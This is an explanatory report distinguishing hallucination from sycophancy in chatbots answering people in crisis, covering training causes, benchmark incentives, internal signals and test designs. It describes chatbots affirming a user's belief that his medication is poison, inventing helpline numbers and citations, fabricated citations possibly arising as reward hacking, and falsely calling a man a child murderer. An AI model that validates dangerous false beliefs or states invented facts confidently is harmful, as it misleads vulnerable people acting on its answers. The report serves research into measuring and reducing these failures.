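# Hallucination as a cause of harm to chatbot users in crisis, as distinct from sycophancy

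## Hallucination, sycophancy and people in crisis

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue what a user types. People consult them about work, school and illness, and sometimes in a crisis. A model may state something false as fact, which researchers call hallucination. It may also slant its answer toward what the user already thinks or hopes, which they call sycophancy. Either can harm a person who has to act on the answer before anyone can check it.

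Two invented exchanges show the difference between hallucination and sycophancy. In one, a woman tells a chatbot that she is frightened of what she might do and asks for the number of a suicide helpline in her country. The chatbot replies kindly and names a helpline, but when she dials the number it gave her, the line is dead.

In the other case, a man writes that the tablets his psychiatrist prescribed are poison and are making him feel so slow. The chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense, that the tablets are poisoning him and that he is right to trust his body. It does not warn him about stopping suddenly or suggest that he ring the doctor or a pharmacist.

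### The terms

The dead phone number is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. The model was not agreeing with the woman, because she had no opinion about what the number should be. The reply about the tablets shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear.

The reply validated the man, meaning that it affirmed his belief. Validation can apply to a belief, a feeling or a plan, and much of it is harmless or kind, but it does harm when the thing affirmed is false or dangerous. A reply could have accepted that he feels slow and frightened, which is true, without agreeing that the tablets are poison. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes much the same distinction, setting its models the aim of not "affirming ungrounded beliefs" that may be connected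 with distress. In the company's sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The sample reply takes his fear seriously but tells him flatly that no aircraft can do that.

The missing warning about stopping the tablets is an omission, meaning that the reply left out safety information the situation called for. Omissions need a separate name because a reply can contain one even when every sentence in it is true. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) counted hallucinations and omissions separately in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*. They generated 2,075 mental health questions, varying the user's background, the topic, the situation and the emotional tone, and put them to Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model. Three annotators then marked each answer. Hallucinations, which the researchers defined as clinically incorrect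 statements or fabricated medical resources, appeared in 6.5% of answers, and omissions in 13.2%. On questions about crisis and suicidality, the rates were 4.3% for hallucinations and 36.2% for omissions. The 4.3% rests on seven answers out of 163, and all the rates come from a single, now dated model answering questions that another model wrote. They don't show how often today's chatbots fail, but they are good reason to count omissions as well as false statements.

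Hallucination and sycophancy can overlap, and treating them as mutually exclusive causes a good deal of confusion. "Hallucination" describes the false statement itself, while "sycophancy" describes what pushed the model toward it. When the chatbot tells the man that his tablets are poisoning him, it presents a false statement as fact, so the reply fits both definitions. Finding out whether his belief caused the error requires comparing the reply with the answer to a neutral prompt, one that gives no hint of what the user believes or hopes. A later section sets out that test. If the model also calls the drug a poison when someone simply asks what it does, agreement cannot be the whole explanation.

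"Hallucination" covers several kinds of error. A model may invent something, such as a helpline that has never existed. It may garble something real, for example by giving another charity's number for a helpline or the dose of a different drug. It may also go beyond a source it is supposed to be reporting, as when a summary of a patient leaflet includes a reassurance that the leaflet does not contain. Such a claim might be true, but it is still an error because the source does not support it, and a reader who trusts the summary has no way of knowing that.

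"Hallucination" remains the usual term, though it has critics. In psychiatry it means perceiving something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room, and a language model that writes a wrong phone number isn't perceiving anything. The term is especially awkward in discussions of psychosis, because the user may be hallucinating in the psychiatric sense while the chatbot is producing errors that go by the same name. Some authors therefore prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for what certain patients with damaged memories do when they fill a gap with an invented memory and sincerely offer it as real. That seems more accurate, though it also borrows from human illness, and some researchers reserve it for errors that change arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again.

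Neither term implies a lie, since a model can make a false statement without believing otherwise or wanting to mislead anyone. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that the training objective favours plausible text over accurate text, and that chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is right. Whether models ever deceive deliberately is a separate dispute, and the woman's call fails either way.

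A better system could have responded to her in several ways. One is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing. The system could have told her that it didn't have a reliable number. Another is grounding, which means tying an answer to a retrieved or verified source instead of the model's memory. The system could have copied the number from a current directory. With a handoff, the transfer of a conversation from a chatbot to a human helper, she wouldn't have needed to dial at all. At the very least, the reply could have sounded unsure. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. A system that gives right and wrong numbers in the same assured tone is poorly calibrated in how it sounds, which is what matters to her.

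The man's exchange could go on for weeks. If each reply made him more sure that the tablets were poison, and then that the psychiatrist knew it, he would be in what people now call a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user grows steadily more certain of a false belief.

### What makes a situation a crisis

A crisis is a situation in which a person must decide soon, the stakes are high and checking an answer is hard. All three conditions must hold. Choosing a cancer treatment has very high stakes, but it usually isn't a crisis in this sense because there is time for a second opinion. A wrong answer about vitamins does little damage because the person can ask a pharmacist later.

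Four kinds of situation fit the description. A person in suicidal distress may try to reach help only once. In a medical emergency, such as a suspected stroke or an overdose, there may be only minutes to act. In a public disaster, such as a flood or a wildfire, the facts change by the hour and the official lines may be jammed. Psychosis and mania fit less neatly, because an episode can build over weeks. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions; mania is a state of extreme energy and elation or irritability, with poor judgement.) They fit mainly because the illness impairs a person's ability to check information. Decisions during an episode can still be sudden, such as stopping a drug or confronting a neighbour.

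People often ask chatbots about health when they can't easily check the answers with a clinician. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in the United States happen outside normal clinic hours. A clinic that opens forty hours a week is closed for about three quarters of the week, so an even spread of questions would produce roughly the same figure. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults chose to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health is the main subject of about one conversation in ten over the whole day, and its share peaks at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. Some of the people asking at that hour are early risers with minor complaints, but few of them could get a doctor on the phone.

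### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In January the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Surveys by the health research organisation KFF found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*.

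Most health-related use of chatbots has nothing to do with a crisis. People want to understand a lab result or prepare for an appointment. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked 3,488 American adults in June about eight health-related reasons for using chatbots, and 34% gave at least one. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If a chatbot falsely reassures someone making that decision, they can end up staying at home when they should be in hospital.

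Emotional support is also a sizeable part of the traffic. The Rutgers researchers used a classifier to check every conversation for health content. It found some in 22% of them, and a fifth of those were about emotional support, or about 4% of everything the panel discussed. The person in trouble is also not always the one typing. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter asking about her father's chest pain is in a crisis by the definition above, even though she is well herself.

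Figures for acute mental distress are scarcer, and the most detailed come from OpenAI's October 2025 report. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

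The company's percentages are small, but they represent many people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu cites alongside the estimates in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That works out to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes a report in the newsletter Big Technology. If the rates had stayed the same, the two groups would now number about 1.8 million and 840,000. That assumption is very uncertain because the rates are more than a year old and both the models and the users have changed.

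The estimates are also uncertain because, as OpenAI itself explains, detecting something rare produces false alarms. Suppose that seven users in every 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector wrongly flags another seven. It would be right about more than 99.9% of healthy users, yet half of the people it flagged would be healthy. Missed cases, on the other hand, make the count too low, and some users appear in more than one category. The estimates also come from OpenAI itself, and Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work there until late 2024, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The estimates are good enough to show that at least hundreds of thousands of people are involved, but probably not to support much finer comparisons.

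These figures also describe users rather than answers, so they don't show how many people in distress received a false statement. OpenAI did estimate that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. But each of those percentages combines every sort of failure within its area, so an invented helpline and an affirmed delusion would count alike. There is also outside evidence of improvement. The research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, and concluded that newer models respond significantly better when the crisis is obvious. The newer models still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide.

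### Where the attention has gone

Public discussion of chatbot harm centres on sycophancy. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* attributes AI-fuelled delusions to chatbots that affirm or encourage grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode, and says the danger to them is that chatbots validate distorted beliefs. The clinical literature also focuses on sycophancy. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have met such patients in their own practice, describe a loop in which human raters reward agreeable answers during training, the model learns to validate users, and a vulnerable user's beliefs harden in response.

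This account may well explain most of what happens in long conversations with deluded users, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains everything. The journalist Kashmir Hill, in a passage that Raicu quotes, listed the two faults separately when she wrote that she had known chatbots "could be sycophantic and that they can hallucinate". She was surprised by how far they could go into a fictional role-play, for days or weeks, until some users believed the false things the chatbot told them. In each case, it remains an open question how many of the falsehoods began with the user and how many with the model.

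Sycophancy may also be prominent in the known cases because it is easier to notice than hallucination. A sycophantic conversation leaves hundreds of pages of transcript, with agreement throughout, for a family, a reporter or a court to read, whereas a wrong phone number takes up one line and looks correct until somebody dials it. The prominence of sycophancy in the known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common it is among all harmful conversations, although some lawsuits, discussed in later sections, do include complaints about plain falsehoods.

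Developers need evidence of how much of the harm to people in crisis comes from plain false statements and how much from agreement, because the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to challenge its users might have helped the man with the tablets, but it would not have helped the woman, who asked a neutral question and got a false answer.

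## Why language models state false things with confidence

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant using example dialogues, human ratings and automatically scored tasks. Pretraining creates a tendency to invent details when the model lacks information, and post-training often fails to remove it.

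### From training text to a wrong phone number

When someone asks for the phone number of a small local clinic, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining has raised the probability of tokens that tend to come next in real text, so the model favours continuations that are plausible given the preceding words. The pretraining objective doesn't check whether those continuations are true.

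The model has processed thousands of phone numbers with the same area code and length, so it gets the form right. The last six digits follow no pattern. If many pages repeat them next to the clinic's name, the model can learn them much as it learns a proverb. If only one page does, or none, the probability spreads over many strings of digits. The model still produces one, because digits usually come next in text like this. The result looks like a number from the right town, but if the six digits are a pure guess, it has a one in a million chance of reaching the clinic.

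Language models repeat mistakes in their training text, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

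### Writing true statements and recognising them

Their argument compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a finished statement is valid. For the judging task, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. One simply counts a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

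error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible falsehoods and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the model classifies a falsehood as valid, it has given that falsehood a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes generate it. The falsehood has at most half that probability of appearing in the classification test, which explains the factor of two. When the model classifies a truth as invalid, it has given that truth too little probability. A calibrated model must still put as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. Because there are few valid statements,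 they can account for only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

Birthdays are a good way to check the formula. For a person the model has never come across, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates does no better than a coin toss at judging whether a date is correct, so its error rate in judging is one half. By the formula, it must then be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time when it names a date, or about 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a random guess among 365 dates.

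The second result estimates how many facts are like this from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning uses an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Many one-off birthdays in the data are therefore a sign that many more are missing from it, and the result doesn't assume that models forget what they have seen once.

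The bound assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, so one person's birthday gives no information about another's. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. The bound is weaker in small samples because a correction term subtracts about 12 percentage points at a million training examples, but only half a point at a billion. It also needs δ to be small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities.

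Papers on hallucination also differ in what they count as true. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as whatever the training distribution contains, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. Under that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement happened to be true. The later work divides statements into valid ones and errors but does not specify who decides which are valid.

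Controlled experiments support the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of such facts. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the model became less calibrated but in some cases hallucinated half as often, the trade-off the theory predicts.

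The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented academic references, even though references appear in many places, including publishers' sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues discuss this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work, and suggest that a neural network may just be a poor way to store such things compared with a database. Similarly, a local clinic's phone number may well appear only once in the training data, but a national helpline's number is probably on thousands of pages, so if a model gets that wrong, rarity is unlikely to be the reason.

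### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorem applies only to calibrated pretrained models, which must make errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be a badly calibrated model of human text, but that wouldn't matter to its users. They conclude that post-training could remove most confident falsehoods, but that developers' incentives discourage it.

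Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this. They blame the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a next token and holds only statistics about which words occur together, so it cannot detect when it lacks the facts. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any it finds no support for. In their tests, it prevented every false answer.

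The experiment shows that an outside check can work where somebody has built a reliable store of facts, but not that this is the only method that can work. A model can also learn when to output "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov grant this, but they regard the phrase as one more text pattern with no knowledge behind it. That claim can be tested, and the work on internal signals described below suggests that there is some knowledge behind it, though not enough.

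*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) raises a harder objection to the incentive account. It distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help determine which answers to withhold.

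Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values for realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model near the bottom of that range that answered 25% of questions wrongly. Reducing its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. If they are right, better incentives would make a model more cautious, but it would also withhold a lot of correct information.

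### How grading rewards guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing someone's birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When another language model grades the answers, even a wrong guess can earn credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that such graders often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

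The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the cost at this threshold as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) The table shows how the same 60% leads to different choices as the penalty changes.

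| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Most benchmarks score answers as in the top row. With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score of answering is p, which is never below zero, so a model should always guess, even at a phone number. For a suicide helpline, a sensible threshold might be 0.99, at which one wrong number would lose as many points as 99 right ones gain. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, and people in crisis are even less likely to.

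For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When they told the models that each wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When they deducted one point per error without telling the models, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. But it lowered the model's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a company that wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would have left it out.

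Simple arithmetic shows that grading rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish whether this causes deployed models to hallucinate, since nobody outside the companies can see how much each score influences training. The most direct test so far is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions to a dozen openly available model versions from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the original ones.

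Both findings fit the incentive account, but another of Naboulsi's predictions failed. The increase was no larger on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest. Naboulsi concedes that obedience alone could produce the same figures, because a model trained to follow instructions will supply references when asked, whether it has any or not. Settling the question would require an experiment that changed the reward during training.

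Language models can state false things even when the user doesn't want a particular answer. The birthday question didn't hint at an answer, and neither did another question the researchers tried, "What does PGGB stand for?" It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Sycophancy has a partly separate origin. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* traces it to training on human feedback.

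### Why the tone stays assured

A model's uncertainty lies in its probabilities, which the reader never sees. A model might give one phone number a 95% probability and, in another conversation, give its best candidate only 2%, yet the sentence around the number can be identical. Anyone who sees all three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave can tell that the model is guessing, but a person who asks once gets a single date, stated as plainly and specifically as a correct one.

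The confident style comes largely from the training text. People who write down a phone number usually have it in front of them, and directories list numbers without caveats. In *Large language models like ChatGPT need a way to express different degrees of confidence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests that models have learned the authoritative style of much internet writing and use it even when they get the facts wrong. He doesn't test this explanation, but it fits how pretraining works.

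Post-training can then widen the gap between how confident a model sounds and how accurate it is. DeVilling, cited in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), argues that training on human ratings rewards fluent assertion over well-founded assertion. Some direct evidence of lost calibration comes from OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. They show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the joint paper, blames training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

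In other cases, the model's confident tone matches the high probability it assigns internally to a false answer. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that in some of the models it tested, false answers more often had high token probabilities than low ones. This could easily happen when a helpline has changed its number but hundreds of old pages still list the previous one. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". Teaching a model to express uncertainty would not catch them, because the model has little uncertainty about these answers.

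### Signals inside the model

Some interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a network, have looked for signals that determine whether a model answers or declines. Research from 2025 suggests that declining is the default. Signals that favour "I can't answer" stay active unless the model recognises the name in the question, which suppresses them. The model may then answer even when it doesn't know the fact requested. For example, a famous charity's name might suppress these signals even though the model never learned the charity's phone number in the user's country.

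Some evidence for such signals comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They found one internal feature that was active for names the model could recall facts about and another that was active for names it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar names, while strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent sports player.

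Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the "unknown" feature, then tested whether the model relies on either feature in ordinary use. They paired questions about known and unknown names and copied a feature's value from one question into the other, which kept the value within its normal range. This reproduced only a small fraction of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. The large effects appeared when the researchers pushed the feature far beyond that range. The same method did detect an effect for a different signal, one that governs refusals, so the small result was not simply due to an insensitive method. The features track familiarity, but the decision to answer seems to depend mostly on something else.

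*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models of modest size just before each wrote the first word of its response. It compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an "I don't know". The difference predicted which the model then did in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models held some information about what they could not answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

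The order of processing inside the network suggests why. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the parts that push towards answering tend to sit earlier than the parts that push towards declining. Support for answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, and the later signals against it are often too weak to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read these parts directly. Its choices between answering and declining were right more often than the models' default choices, by 12 percentage points, so the models were evidently not using all the information they had.

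Some of their other evidence is open to Che and Li's objection, since it involved amplifying parts of the network by up to a thousand times. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation, because all of the unanswerable ones either had no definite answer or came with a text that left the answer out. A question about a clinic's phone number does have an answer, and a model that has learned the wrong number may have a much weaker warning signal, or none.

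## How to tell whether hallucination or sycophancy caused a false answer

One way to find the cause of a false answer is to change what the user says and see whether the answer changes. This is more practical than examining signals inside the network, which can't yet explain why a model gave a particular false answer. For the man who thought his tablets were poison, a tester would ask the chatbot three versions of the question. The neutral version is "What does this drug do?" The second adds his false belief, "I think it's poison", and the third instead adds a true belief, "I think it's a standard treatment". Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the stated belief.

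| Neutral prompt | False belief stated | True belief stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Hallucination: the belief makes no difference |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Sycophancy |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lacks the fact and adopts whatever the user suggests |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Any added opinion unsettles the model |

Testers often leave out the version of the question in which the user states a true belief, but it can reveal two problems that the other versions miss. A model that doesn't have the fact may adopt any suggestion, so it answers correctly when the user happens to be right. A model may also be so sensitive to changes in the prompt that even a correct opinion makes its answers worse, which agreement with the user can't explain.

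### The arithmetic

Answers vary from run to run, so the test needs many questions, or many runs of one question. Let e0 be the error rate on the neutral prompt and e1 the rate when the user states the false belief. The difference, e1 − e0, is due to sycophancy. If e0 is 6% and e1 is 15%, sycophancy accounts for 9 of every 15 false answers given when the user states the belief, and the other 6, or 40%, would have occurred without it.

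The 40% figure is correct only if stating the false belief never corrects an error. It might sometimes do so, for instance if an odd suggestion leads the model to work through the question more carefully. If this happens on 2 questions in 100, only 4 of the 15 false answers (27%) would have occurred without the belief, and the belief caused the other 11. In general, the share that would have occurred anyway is (e0 − c)/e1, where c is the rate of such corrections. So 40% is an upper limit, and the belief caused false answers on at least a fraction e1 − e0 of the questions.

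Researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing a model's answers to both versions of each question. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does this with models that had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It treats a shift from right to wrong, or from uncertain to wrong, as consistent with sycophancy. It counts shifts from right to uncertain separately, because answering "uncertain" is not agreement.

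A model's correct answer to a related question doesn't prove that it gave a false answer to please the user. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and separately asked about the two facts that decided the choice. One Claude configuration got both facts right on 76% of the questions, but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its wrong choices, even though no user had expressed an opinion. The neutral version therefore has to be the same question, worded the same way.

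*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) meets that standard in a test of medical questions. The models first answered each question on its own, and about 90% of roughly 600,000 first answers were right. A user then pressed a false claim over multiple turns, and this part of the test counted only the cases where the first answer was right. If a model drops a correct answer it has just given, sycophancy is a better explanation than ignorance.

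Even when a model's answer really does shift toward the user's opinion, the model may be treating that opinion as evidence, which it often is, rather than trying to please. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates these explanations by adding one sentence in favour of a wrong answer and attributing it to the user, a friend, an expert or a reference work. If a friend's opinion moves the model as far as the user's does, the model is probably giving too much weight to anything in the prompt. That problem would need a different remedy from deference to the user in particular.

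Another useful check is to reverse the claim. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove false mathematical statements, and they often tried. When the researchers also asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite statements, it tried in 97.7% of cases. It generally tried to prove whichever version it was given, which a fixed mistaken view can't explain.

### Training models to be warm

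The best-known experiment to measure both error rates is by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the results, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every factual detail but also to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, according to the July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

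The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. They asked each question alone, with a personal remark such as an expression of sadness, and with a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

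| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A false belief from the user raised the original models' error rates, and raised the warm models' even more. The gap between them was 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, but in the same analysis it was already 6.8 points, more than half of that, on bare questions with neither. A bare exam question contains no opinion to agree with, yet warm training raised errors on the medical exam by 8.6 points, more than on any other task.

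Warm models are also more likely to answer plain medical questions falsely, so flattery doesn't explain all of their lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish why this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or that human raters reward warmth over correctness. Their main comparison also has no version in which users state a true belief, so it can't separate deference from a general loss of stability when users add opinions.

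Researchers also dispute whether warmth caused the errors. Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, training models on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone and using nearly ten times as many conversations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with warm replies, and sometimes more. One DeepSeek model's score on general knowledge dropped from 49% to 35% after training on the unaltered replies and to 44% after training on the warm ones.

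The two results may be compatible. The cold control used the larger models, while two of the three models that Shi and colleagues trained had only 8 billion parameters, and further training may damage small models more easily. Their prompting test is also evidence against ruling out warmth as a cause. With no training at all, an instruction to be warm in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%, while an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. Their data are weaker evidence about sycophancy, because on their measure the models gave a non-sycophantic answer less than 7% of the time before any training, so that rate had little room to fall.

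Sycophancy can also rise on its own. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic, and found that their accuracy was similar on neutral questions. When a user kept pressing a wrong view, the strongly sycophantic persona switched to wrong answers most often and the objective one least often. Sycophancy therefore raised e1 but hardly changed e0, whereas warm training raised both.

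### Hard cases

Some false answers are unwelcome to the user. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third and had received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, though the reply correctly stated his home town and that he has three sons. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, alleging a breach of the accuracy rule in European data protection law. It asked for the deletion of the false story, a correction to the model and a fine.

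Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that the group searched newspaper archives and found no real event behind the story. According to The Decoder, it is also unclear where the true details came from. Those details made the false ones more believable, and Holmen feared that readers would believe them. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he says in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Sycophancy can't explain the answer, because his prompt was already neutral and he did not want to hear what ChatGPT told him.

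In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit for posts about sycophancy and also found less extreme examples, in which people complained that ChatGPT had invented things and then blamed them for misunderstanding. One user wrote that it kept giving wrong information, twisted their words when they objected and repeatedly sent links to a crisis hotline. Nobody has verified these posts, but they describe errors that persisted against the user's wishes.

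A reassuring false answer to a neutral question is harder to classify. A web page about the warm-model study from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example. If someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response". The answer resembles sycophancy because it is comforting. Under the test, it counts as hallucination because the user gave no hint of wanting it.

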